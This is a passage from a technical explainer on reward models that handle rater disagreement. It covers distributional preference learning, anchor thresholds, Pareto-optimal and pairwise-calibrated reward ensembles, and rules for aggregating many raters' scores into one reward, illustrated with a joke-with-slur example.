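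Developers also need labels to check a finished model. Gordon and colleagues found that their aggregate toxicity model made larger errors for Black raters than for White ones, which they could detect only because the data recorded race. Such a check compares group averages, so it works even if race reveals little about any one rater. To predict what a particular recruited rater will find harmful, though, a developer should use that person's past ratings rather than the label they were recruited for.

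## Reward models that predict a spread of scores

A developer with no record of who the raters were can still train a distributional reward model, which predicts how likely each score is for a response. Such a model can distinguish between two jokes with the same average score, such as one that everyone finds mildly tasteless and one that most people enjoy but a few find appalling.

### What a spread can mean

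A wide spread can have three causes. Raters may disagree and would give the same scores if asked again. A single rater may be inconsistent, calling a joke harmless in the morning and harmful in the afternoon. Or the reward model may have trained on too few similar responses to predict what raters would say.

Suppose 6 of 10 raters pick response A over response B. The share of all potential raters who prefer A could easily be anywhere from 30% to 85%. Collecting more ratings narrows that range but doesn't reduce the disagreement. If 600 of 1,000 raters pick A, the developer knows the share to within about 3 points, but the raters are still split about 60 to 40. To tell whether raters firmly disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent, the developer has to ask the same people the same question twice.

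Distributional preference learning (DPL), proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, predicts a spread of scores that combines disagreement between raters with each rater's own inconsistency, since both are hidden context. This spread isn't meant to reflect a lack of data, so it may remain even with unlimited comparisons. With limited comparisons, the predicted spread can be wrong, and nothing in the output shows this.

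### Two ways to represent the spread

The mean-and-variance form of DPL describes each response's scores with a bell curve, also called a normal or Gaussian distribution. The reward model returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice, as it does for a Bradley-Terry model.

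Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The means differ by 0.5 and the combined standard deviation is √4.25, or about 2.06, so the formula gives a probability of Φ(0.24), or 60%, that the rater picks A. The loss is 0.52 if the rater picks A and 0.91 if the rater picks B. A Bradley-Terry model would express the same 60% as a score gap of 0.39, and it would treat two dull responses that hardly anyone can tell apart in the same way.

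The categorical form uses a fixed set of evenly spaced scores and returns a probability for each. Its loss is

−log (sum over all pairs of scores i, j of P(A gets i) × P(B gets j) × w)

where w is 1 if i is higher than j, ½ if they are equal and 0 if i is lower. Take the scores −1, 0 and 1. If a joke with a slur gets 1 from 60% of raters and −1 from the rest, and a clean joke gets 0 from half and 1 from half, the slur wins outright with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Both jokes get 1 with probability 0.30, and half of that counts as a win, so the total is 45%. This form can represent two opposed camps. A bell curve has a single peak, which may fall at a score that nobody would give.

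### Measuring hidden context with r²

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on the same numbers between 0 and 1 that they had used to check their Borda count result. DPL predicted wide distributions for numbers from 0.8 upward, where a hidden coin flip sets the value, even though the training data did not include the flips.

To summarize a whole dataset, they use a version of r², the share of variation that a model's inputs explain:

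r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance around them)

In the artificial data, each alternative is a number equal to its true average value, so the variance of the means is 1/12, or 0.083. The coin flip affects only a fifth of the alternatives but adds an average variance of 0.163 across all of them, two thirds of the total. The true r² is therefore 0.083/0.246, or 0.34.

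They then trained DPL models on each half of HH-RLHF and on the two halves together:

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Pooling the helpfulness and harmlessness data hides which question each rater was answering, and r² falls in both forms of the model. Harmlessness has a lower r² than helpfulness. This would be consistent with greater disagreement about harm, but the two halves of the data also contain different kinds of prompts, and r² doesn't distinguish disagreement from careless rating. The two forms give very different r² values for the same data, so an r² of 0.89 doesn't mean hidden context causes 11% of the variation in people's judgments. The same models also served as a guard against jailbreaks by ranking responses by a low quantile of their predicted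 scores.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

In the example with a 60% preference, doubling all four numbers gives means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 4 and 1. The difference in means is then 1 and the combined standard deviation is √17, or about 4.12. The ratio is still 0.24, so the prediction is still 60%. Adding 5 to both means also leaves the prediction unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that this holds for every Gaussian reward model, so comparisons alone can't determine its means and variances, however many there are. Comparisons also can't determine the level of a Bradley-Terry model's scores, but the model's formula fixes the amount of noise and therefore the scale.

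The proof applies one shift and one scaling factor to all responses. The problem is worse in practice because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. A model could double its scores on one prompt, halve them on another, and still predict every comparison equally well.

Some uses of the spread don't depend on the shift and scale of the scores. The 10% quantile, the score that a response exceeds 90% of the time, is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. It is −1.56 for A and −0.14 for B, so a cautious developer would choose B even though A wins 60% of comparisons. Doubling the scores changes the quantiles to −3.13 and −0.28, which leaves B ahead. Any quantile ranks the responses to one prompt in the same order whatever the shift and scale, so best-of-n selection by quantile picks the same response.

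Spreads can't be safely compared across prompts. Suppose the scores for a response about immigration have a standard deviation of 2 and those for a recipe have a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying all the scores for the recipe prompt by 8 raises the recipe's standard deviation to 4 without changing any predicted comparison. A developer who sends the responses with the widest spread to human reviewers is therefore relying on the network to keep a consistent scale across prompts. It may do so, since it uses the same parameters for all of them, but it could fit the data equally well without one. The predicted vote share for a pair of responses is a safer guide, because shifting and scaling the scores don't change it.

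The ambiguity also affects r² when the calculation covers many prompts. If two prompts each have two responses with mean scores of 1 and 0, and every standard deviation is 1, then r² is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. Adding 10 to both means for the second prompt raises r² to 0.96 without changing any predicted comparison between responses to the same prompt. The fall in r² on the combined HH-RLHF data is still suggestive of disagreement, because the same method produced all the figures, but it does not measure disagreement directly.

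The categorical form has a similar problem. Its loss depends only on which score is higher, so changing the scores from −1, 0 and 1 to −1, 0 and 100 leaves the fit unchanged but changes the means, variances and r². Quantiles still keep their order under such a change.

### When the wrong response looks divisive

DPL's loss also treats the scores of two responses as independent, although the same rater judges both. Suppose A and B are jokes with the same slur, A is slightly wittier, and C is a clean joke. Everyone prefers A to B. 60% of raters prefer both A and B to C, and the other 40% prefer C to both.

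The mean-and-variance form can fit these votes almost perfectly by giving A and B means of 2.6 and 2.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and C a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 10. It then predicts that A and B each beat C about 60% of the time and that A beats B more than 99% of the time. But this fit puts the wide spread on C, the clean joke. Moving the spread to A and B, the jokes with the slur, would make the form predict a close contest between them, although raters unanimously prefer A.

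The comparisons show that raters disagree about the *difference* between a joke with a slur and one without, but they don't show which joke is controversial. In this case, a developer who penalized responses with a wide spread of predicted scores would penalize the joke that nobody objects to.

### Two anchor thresholds

Judging responses individually can solve both problems. Fang and colleagues set two thresholds on the score scale, such as 0 for "acceptable" and 2 for "good", and label whether each response reaches them. The probability that a response reaches a threshold τ is Φ((μ − τ)/σ).

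If a response's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, it reaches the lower threshold 69% of the time and the upper one 31% of the time. Doubling both the mean and the standard deviation leaves the first figure at 69% but raises the second to 50%, so only the upper threshold distinguishes the two versions in this case.

To recover the mean and standard deviation, one first finds the value z for which Φ(z) equals each share. For 69% and 31%, these are z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5. Then

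σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) = 2 / 1 = 2

μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁ = 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1

If the scores follow a bell curve, two thresholds are always enough, because two known shares give two equations for the two unknowns. In the joke example, nearly everyone would call the clean joke acceptable, so its spread could no longer be wide.

The method assumes that "acceptable" means the same to everyone. If strict raters set a higher threshold, the estimated spread will include their strictness. This may not matter much for harm, since disagreements about harm are often about where to set the threshold.

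Fang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated votes, where they knew the true means and standard deviations. The model with anchors recovered both. It still did better than the model without anchors when they corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels.

Their tests on real preference data are less informative about disagreement because those datasets had no suitable human labels. Instead, an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model scored each response, and the researchers set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each response got one label from one automated judge, which doesn't show how many people would find the response acceptable. The learned spread may partly reflect how hard that judge is to predict. When the judge was a DeepSeek model, safety made up only 10% of the score.

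Anchors improved accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. After training on the MultiPref dataset, the versions with anchors were right 78% to 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the Gaussian model without them. Bradley-Terry models reached 72% when trained on vote shares and 76% when trained on majority labels. But on another benchmark, of human preferences, one version with anchors scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% scored by the Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares.

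The researchers next used the reward models to train a small Llama policy with PPO and to select the best of up to 64 responses. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the results. In best-of-n selection, the versions with anchors chose better responses than the others did, and ranking by a lower quantile worked better than ranking by a higher one.

In PPO, policies trained against the Gaussian model without anchors soon got worse, while those trained against the versions with anchors stayed stable. The ambiguity could explain part of this, because best-of-n depends only on the order of responses to a prompt, but in PPO a prompt with inflated scores can have more influence on the policy. It can't explain all of it, because the policy trained against the majority-label Bradley-Terry model also got worse, and that model's scale is fixed. UltraRM also returns one score per response, so we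 can't tell from this test whether people who disagree with the majority would have liked the results.

### Unanimous and split votes

A Bradley-Terry model could in principle reveal disagreement through small gaps between scores, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Diverging Preferences*. They used MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

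They trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama 3 8B, either on majority labels or on every rater's vote. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher:

| Raters' votes | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
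| Strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Majority labels discard information about disagreement before training starts, because a 4–0 vote and a 3–1 vote become the same label. Training on all votes made the models less confident, but by about the same amount whether raters agreed or diverged on a pair. One likely reason is that a reward model learns broad features that most raters reward, such as length. It then predicts a clear win for a much longer response even when half the raters dislike the length. Length was a factor in 38% of the diverging MultiPref pairs that the researchers examined by hand, and in 44% of those from HelpSteer2.

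They also measured how often a model ranked a random diverging pair as more divided than a random agreed pair, where guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49. The original mean-and-variance form of DPL scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2. However, it predicted raters' choices 53% and 57% of the time, about 10 points below the Bradley-Terry models.

Zhang and colleagues improved on DPL by using the strength of raters' preferences. In their version, a difference in scores of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. These fixed cutoffs also set the scale of the scores, because doubling every score would predict too many strong preferences.

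Their version also allows a rater's two scores to be correlated. If two responses have scores with standard deviations of 1 and means that differ by 0.5, the response with the higher mean scores higher 64% of the time when the scores are independent and 87% when their correlation is 0.9. During training, the researchers set the correlation according to the share of raters who called the pair a tie. This would not help with the two jokes that share a slur, because everyone prefers the wittier one and nobody calls the pair a tie.

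With these changes, the model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted raters' choices about as well as the Bradley-Terry models. A model that predicted the distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These are improvements, but models with these scores would still misjudge many pairs.

The researchers then used the ratings model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They measured how likely each response was to get a 1 or a 5 and read the 50 prompts with the highest values. In 21 of them, some chatbots had complied and others had refused. Predicted spread may therefore help developers find prompts where people disagree about refusing, but the researchers didn't check how common such prompts were in the rest of the benchmark.

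### Matching repeated ratings

A stricter test compares the whole predicted distribution with people's ratings. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that can return a distribution of any shape. It uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt and response, to produce a score. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which may form one cluster or several.

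The shape of the predicted distribution matters because a bell curve fits badly when raters disagree widely, as they often do in HelpSteer2. On a scale from 0 to 4, raters' helpfulness scores for the same response differed by at least 2 points in 43% of cases, and 24% of responses got both low and high scores.

On helpfulness, the diffusion model's predicted distributions were closer to the human ratings than a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall distribution for every response. The earth mover's distance was 0.80 points for the model and 1.03 for the baseline, and the model was also better on two other measures of distance. On correctness, the model was better by earth mover's distance (0.85 against 1.02) but slightly worse than the baseline on the other two measures.

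No model could reach a distance of zero on this test, because the scores from a few raters vary by chance. If people are evenly split between a score of 1 and a score of 3, any three raters will split 2–1 or 3–0, so even a model that correctly predicts the even split would be off by 0.5 points on average. A distance of 0.80 may therefore be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

The model returned several separate clusters for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most 1 point, and for 63% of responses that received both low and high ratings. Multiple clusters were therefore more common when raters disagreed, but they also appeared often when raters roughly agreed, so a developer could not treat them as proof that raters split into distinct groups.

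The spread was more useful for deciding when not to trust the reward model than for choosing among responses. On harmlessness comparisons from another benchmark, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.5% when Wang and colleagues left out the 30% of pairs with the most uncertain outcomes. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean score, which leaves nothing out, improved the choice among three responses only from 62.5% to 62.8%.

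Neither MultiPref nor HelpSteer2 is a good test of disagreement about harm. In MultiPref, raters also judged which response was more harmless, and Wang and colleagues found full agreement on 87% of pairs. Raters probably agreed so often because few ordinary requests raise a question of harm. DICES would be a harder test because its conversations are provocative.

### Asking a language model for the split

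A developer without repeated ratings could ask a language model what share of people would object to a response. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. It compared ordinary chat models, with and without instructions to reason step by step, with DeepSeek-R1 models, which had learned to reason by solving problems that a program can check. The models had between 8 and 671 billion parameters.

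Asking for a percentage worked much better than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. On items where at least a third of raters dissented, step-by-step reasoning usually helped the chat models. On hate speech, for example, it reduced their average error from 23 to 21 percentage points when the prompt contained no examples. The R1 models were off by 22 points, and they had larger average errors than the chat models with step-by-step reasoning on all five sets of divided items.

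Reasoning itself is therefore probably not the cause. Ni and colleagues read 40 pairs of answers and found that R1 usually assumed everyone would apply the rating guidelines the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with one correct answer may encourage that assumption. On randomly chosen hate speech posts, where people mostly agreed, R1 models came closer to the human split than chat models did. The results may not carry over to newer models, which are trained differently.

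All of these errors on divided items are large. The minority's share was always between a third and a half, so a model that predicted 50% every time would never be off by more than 17 points. It would beat the averages for hate speech without using any information about the posts, which is also a weakness of the test.

A model can do well on other measures of uncertainty and still have this problem. If 60% of raters call a post hateful, a model that is certain the majority will say "hateful" is rightly confident, but its answer leaves out the other 40%. Ni and colleagues got better predictions on most of their datasets by training much smaller models directly on the share of raters who chose each label. On random hate speech posts, the better of these was off by 11.5 points, compared with 13.5 for the best language model. Such training requires thousands of items that several people have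 rated, which few preference datasets include.

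## Distributions over whole reward functions

A distributional reward model predicts how the scores for one response vary, but not which scores belong to the same rater. Suppose X and Y are two responses to a question about assisted dying, and each rater finds each response either acceptable or harmful. Here are two populations of raters:

| Responses the rater accepts | First population | Second population |
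|---|---|---|
| Only X | 50% | 0% |
| Only Y | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 50% |

In both populations, half the raters accept X and half accept Y, so each response has the same spread of scores in both. Comparisons don't distinguish the populations either. The first population splits evenly between X and Y. Nobody in the second has a preference, so it also splits evenly if raters break ties at random.

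The spreads for X and Y describe each response separately, while the table shows the joint distribution, which gives the share of raters who hold each combination of views. Only the joint distribution shows that raters in the first population disagree about which response is better, while those in the second are indifferent between the two. In the first population, a chatbot that always gives X dissatisfies one half of the raters, and one that always gives Y dissatisfies the other half. In the second, the same half is dissatisfied either way, so the developer should look for a third response that this half would accept. Showing users both responses would give everyone in the first population something acceptable, but only half of the second.

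### Linking ratings to raters

The direct remedy is to have each rater score both responses and to record that the two scores came from one person. A random ID number is enough, with no name or demographic details. Without this link, the information is lost. Shuffling each question's answers among survey respondents causes the same loss, because it keeps the average for every question but destroys the correlations between questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses shuffled answers as a baseline when it tests whether language models reproduce the correlations between people's answers to a values survey.

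Developers who collect only comparisons can ask the same rater the same question twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a 50–50 vote in anonymous forced choices fits random answers, lasting conflict and indifference equally well. They measure lasting conflict as

τ = 2 × (how often two different raters disagree − how often one rater, asked twice, gives different answers)

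In the first population, two raters disagree 50% of the time and no one changes their answer when asked again, so τ is 1. In the second, two raters also disagree 50% of the time, but each rater changes their answer 50% of the time, so τ is 0. Repeating questions doesn't distinguish indifference from carelessness, but offering a "tie" option does. Ties alone wouldn't show that half the raters find both responses harmful, so ratings are also needed.

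The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, given that person's views. An indifferent rater who remembers and repeats the first answer would look like someone with a firm opinion. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reach a similar result for scores. Standard methods can't use anonymous comparisons to estimate how much the gap between two responses' scores varies across raters, but pairs of comparisons from the same person make an estimate possible. However, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of repeated comparisons per person, two populations can give the same answers and still require opposite rankings.

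### Pareto-optimal preference learning

A developer can learn a set of whole reward functions instead of a spread of scores for each response. Each function scores every response, as a single rater would, so the set can represent which judgments tend to occur together.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, argue for this approach by criticizing distributional preference learning (DPL). In their example, a robot or other system can pass through three states, A, B and C. One group gains a point from A and a point from B, while an equally large group gains a point only from C. Going through A and B gives the first group 2 points and the second none, while going through B and C gives each group 1. DPL can't distinguish the unfair path from the fair one, because the spread of points is the same for each state.

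The researchers direct this criticism at multi-step tasks and say it is not an issue in the usual fine-tuning of chatbots, where each response gets its own score. That is right if the developer only wants to avoid responses that many people find harmful. But suppose a chatbot gives 100 responses and 10% of raters object to each. The same tenth of the raters may object every time, or every rater may object to ten responses. Each response has the same spread of scores in both cases, but in the first case the chatbot fails the same people every time.

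Their method, Pareto-optimal preference learning (POPL), treats every comparison as a test, which a reward function passes if it ranks the two responses as the rater did. A function is Pareto-optimal if no other function passes all the same tests and at least one more. The researchers show that if raters make no mistakes, the best function for each group is Pareto-optimal. To find such functions, POPL uses a procedure called lexicase selection:

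1. Start with a pool of random reward functions and shuffle the comparisons.
2. Go through the comparisons in order, dropping every function that fails the current one. If all the remaining functions fail it, skip it.
3. When one function is left or the comparisons run out, copy a surviving function into a new pool.
4. Repeat with new shuffles until the new pool is full. Then change each function slightly at random and start again.

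When two comparisons contradict each other, the one that comes first in the shuffle takes precedence. Because the order changes each time, some selections reflect minority views.

However, a Pareto-optimal function need not match anyone's preferences. Suppose two groups disagree on two prompts. A function that sides with the first group on one prompt and the second group on the other is also Pareto-optimal, because passing any further test would mean failing one it now passes. Anonymous comparisons cannot rule this function out. So although POPL can represent links between judgments, it relies on how the reward model generalizes across prompts to get them right.

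Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested POPL on the combined HH-RLHF data, without telling it whether raters had judged helpfulness or harm. They adjusted only the last layer of an existing reward model, which took less than an hour on one GPU, and kept 100 reward functions. They then measured how often each method scored a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one, ranking responses either by average score or by a low quantile:

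| Method | Harmful response wins, average | Harmful response wins, low quantile | Helpfulness accuracy, average | Helpfulness accuracy, low quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | – | 68.2% | – |
| DPL, mean and variance | 30.5% | 20.3% | 68.4% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | 32.1% | 13.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 15.0% | 66.1% | 65.7% |

POPL was the safest method when ranking by average score, but categorical DPL did slightly better on both measures when ranking by a low quantile. This test therefore gives little reason to prefer a distribution over whole reward functions to a separate score distribution for each response. The test was unlikely to show an advantage for whole functions because it scores each response by itself, and the hidden context is which question raters answered, not who they were.

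### Pairwise calibration

POPL doesn't require the number of functions that hold a view to match the number of people who do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, make that match the goal. They train an ensemble, a set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. For a prompt and two responses, let p be the share of raters who prefer the first response and p̂ the total weight of the functions that score it higher. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

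average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ ε

where the average covers prompts and pairs of responses that an initial policy writes. With perfect calibration, ε is zero.

In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank a joke with a slur first, the clean joke second and a refusal last, while 40% rank the clean joke first, the refusal second and the slur last. Two reward functions, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, match all three pairwise votes exactly. A single reward function has an error of at least 0.107 if the response it scores higher is always predicted to win. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes predicts probabilities instead, but still has an error of about 0.03.

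Even perfect calibration doesn't recover the joint distribution. Halpern and colleagues assume that reward functions never give two responses the same score. For the indifferent population, a calibrated ensemble therefore gives half its weight to functions that score X higher and half to functions that score Y higher, as if the population were in conflict.

Populations with different rankings can also produce the same pairwise votes, as in the earlier example. An ensemble that copies either population is then perfectly calibrated to both. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and accept any calibrated ensemble. Recovering the real types of rater would require rankings of more than two responses. For the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, *MoPLEx* (2026) states that recovering even two types requires rankings of at least four responses.

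### Exact calibration is hard, approximate calibration is not

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even with one prompt and exact vote shares. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one.

The ensemble can be small, but finding the right rankings for it is difficult. Each ranking of m responses corresponds to a list of zeros and ones, one for each pair, and a population's vote shares are a weighted average of such lists. Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings are enough to reproduce any such average. For ten responses, that is 46 of about 3.6 million possible rankings.

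The proof shows that a fast algorithm for finding calibrated ensembles would also solve the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard. That problem is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest of a given list of one-way preferences. Some sets of vote shares are impossible, such as everyone preferring a first response to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. A fast algorithm that always found a calibrated ensemble when one existed could test whether a set of vote shares is possible, and this test could be used to find the best ranking efficiently.

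Approximate calibration needs only about 1/ε reward functions, and the argument resembles the one for an opinion poll. Pick k raters at random and give each one's reward function the same weight. If a share p of the population prefers the first response, the average squared error of the sample's share is

p(1 − p)/k ≤ 1/(4k)

This holds for every pair, and therefore for the average over all pairs. At least one sample does as well as the average sample, so some ensemble of k = 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, has an error of at most ε. However many prompts there are, 25 functions are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01), and 100 are enough for 5 points.

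The result shows that a small ensemble exists but not how to find one, because developers don't have the raters' complete reward functions. It also guarantees little for small groups. A random sample of 25 raters has a 60% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

### Training one function at a time

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble step by step. They train the first reward model to match the share of raters who chose each response, instead of the majority label. They then calculate the residual, p − p̂, for every pair and train the next model to minimize

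average of (residual − 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)))²

After each step, they adjust all the weights to reduce the remaining error.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, and the first model scores A higher. The ensemble then predicts that 100% prefer A, so the residual is −0.3. If the two responses appear in random order during training, the second model fits best when it gives A a probability of 0.5 + (−0.3) = 0.2, which makes it favor B. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the two models together reproduce the raters' 70/30 split.

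The same calculation suggests a risk for harmlessness. If raters unanimously reject a response that explains how to make a bomb, and the first model predicts this, the residual is zero. The second model's best fit is then 0.5, so this step doesn't train it to reject the response. Later steps can correct the ensemble's total, but a policy trained on the second model alone wouldn't benefit.

The researchers trained ensembles of eight models, based on Llama 3 8B, on each of four datasets:

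| Dataset | Pairs | Who voted | Votes per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.6 | 84% |

They compared each ensemble's calibration error on new prompts with the lowest error that any single all-or-nothing function could have. That minimum is 0 for a unanimous pair, 0.0625 for a 3–1 vote and 0.25 for a 2–2 vote. On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had an average error below this minimum, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

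The comparison gives the hypothetical single function an advantage by assuming that it always picks the response the majority chose, but it also counts any single model's prediction as 0% or 100%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a 70% vote directly, with no error. The results therefore don't show that an ensemble predicts votes better than one Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares. As in the test of the diffusion model, chance also limits how accurate the predictions can be. If people are evenly split and four of them vote, even a perfect ensemble will have an average squared error of 0.0625.

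To check whether the models in an ensemble differed, the researchers had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were distinct, though less so for Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. But the examples they present differ mostly in tone and emphasis. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, all five models shown picked a cautious, neutral answer. The researchers did not train on judgments of harm, although MultiPref includes some, and they trained no policies.

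### Who counts as an outlier?

A calibrated ensemble may include a reward function that favors bomb recipes, because a few raters did. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each function a disagreement score, the chance that it disagrees with a random rater about a random pair. A function is an outlier if its score exceeds

β × (lowest possible score) + (β + 1) × √ε

where the developer chooses β, which must be at least 2. They prove that outliers have at most 1/(β − 1) of the ensemble's weight. Removing them leaves an ensemble with a typical error of at most √ε + 1/(β − 1).

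Suppose raters mostly agree, so that the best possible function disagrees with a random rater on 5% of pairs. If β is 6 and the ensemble's typical error is 2 points, an outlier is a function that disagrees on more than 44% of pairs. Outliers have at most 20% of the weight, and removing them leaves a typical error of at most 22 points. The guarantee is much weaker when raters are more divided. In MultiPref, even a function that always picks the majority's choice disagrees with a random rater 37% of the time. With β at 3, an outlier would have to disagree more than 111% of the time, so no function can count as an outlier.

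In judgments of harm, the rare view may come from the people affected. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) notes that most raters may miss coded language that members of the targeted minority recognize. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters from outside the targeted group more often missed harm in content about Asians, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A rare view from the people affected can therefore be stricter or more lenient than the majority's.

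The 44% threshold would not exclude a function that disagrees with the majority only on remarks about one small group, because those remarks make up few of the pairs. The removal procedure might still drop it, because it removes the functions furthest from the ensemble's combined predictions, up to 20% of the weight in this example, without checking each one against the threshold. The loss would be hard to detect from the calibration error, since dropping a function with 2% of the weight changes any predicted vote by at most 2 points.

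Filters for careless raters have a similar problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested three of them on a survey of crowd workers and on DICES-350, whose creators had marked 19 raters as unreliable. The filters often removed raters who disagreed with others and kept unreliable ones. Many unreliable raters were hard to tell from the rest, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, which can often match the majority. Removing more than 5% of raters moved the average ratings further from those of the reliable raters.

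Although this result comes from raters, it suggests that removing a fixed share of an ensemble's reward functions for disagreeing with the rest is risky. A developer could instead read the responses that each outlying function scores highest. A function that rewards bomb recipes and one that penalizes a coded insult can have the same disagreement score, but only the first is a clear case for removal.

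### A jury without names

Like the juries of Gordon and colleagues, an ensemble has members that each evaluate every response, and its weights correspond to jury seats. But the ensemble's members aren't labeled by group, and the training data doesn't show whether a function with 15% of the weight reflects the views of women, of religious people or of no identifiable group. People who object to the ensemble's judgments therefore can't ask for a given group to get more weight.

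With pairwise calibration, raters don't have to disclose their race or religion, and the developer doesn't have to assume that everyone in a group shares one view. Group labels predict people's views poorly anyway. But pairwise calibration gives every rater in the population equal weight, so if three quarters of the raters are White, the ensemble reflects that. The developer can't choose to give some groups more weight, as the moderators did who gave non-White jurors nine of twelve seats.

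A developer could partly identify which reward function represents a known group by collecting comparisons from that group and finding the function that best matches them. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did this for simulated groups, using a set of comparisons 2% as large as the training data. The developer could then give that function more weight, though this would worsen calibration. But if the ensemble never learned the group's view, or the developer removed it as an outlier, changing the weights cannot add it.

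## Turning many judgments into one reward

Group-conditioned reward models, predicted distributions and ensembles of reward functions give a developer many scores for the same response. PPO and best-of-n selection need a single score, so the developer has to choose an aggregation rule to combine them. An ordinary reward model has the Borda count built in, and jury learning uses the median of 100 jury averages. A developer who keeps the separate scores can choose another rule, and that choice can determine whether a chatbot tells a joke with a slur, tells a clean joke or refuses.

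### Four aggregation rules

Four rules cover most of what researchers have proposed:

- The **weighted mean** multiplies each group's average score by the group's weight and adds the results. The weights sum to 1, like shares of jury seats.
- The **median** is the middle score when all the raters' scores stand in order.
- A **lower quantile** is a score near the bottom of that order. The 5% quantile is the lowest score s for which at least 5% of raters gave s or less.
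- The **worst-off group** rule averages the scores within each group and keeps the lowest average.

In the earlier joke example, 60% of raters liked the slur and 40% ranked it last. Suppose now that 2% of raters, taken from the 60%, find any joke on the topic offensive, with or without the slur:

| Response | 58% of raters | 40% of raters | 2% of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, joke with slur | 2 | −10 | −10 |
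| B, joke without slur | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| C, refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each group's weight equals its share of raters, A's mean is 0.58 × 2 + 0.42 × (−10) = −3.04, and B's is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = 0.78. The rules then give these scores:

| Response | Mean | Median | 5% quantile | 1% quantile | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, joke with slur | −3.04 | **2** | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| B, joke without slur | **0.78** | 1 | **1** | −10 | −10 |
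| C, refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |

The median picks the slur because most raters like it, and would still pick it if the other 42% scored it −1,000. The mean picks the clean joke, but this depends on how raters are weighted. The clean joke's mean falls below zero once the 2% have more than one eleventh of the weight. On a jury of twelve, the clean joke is barely ahead of the refusal if the 2% get one seat, and behind it if they get two.

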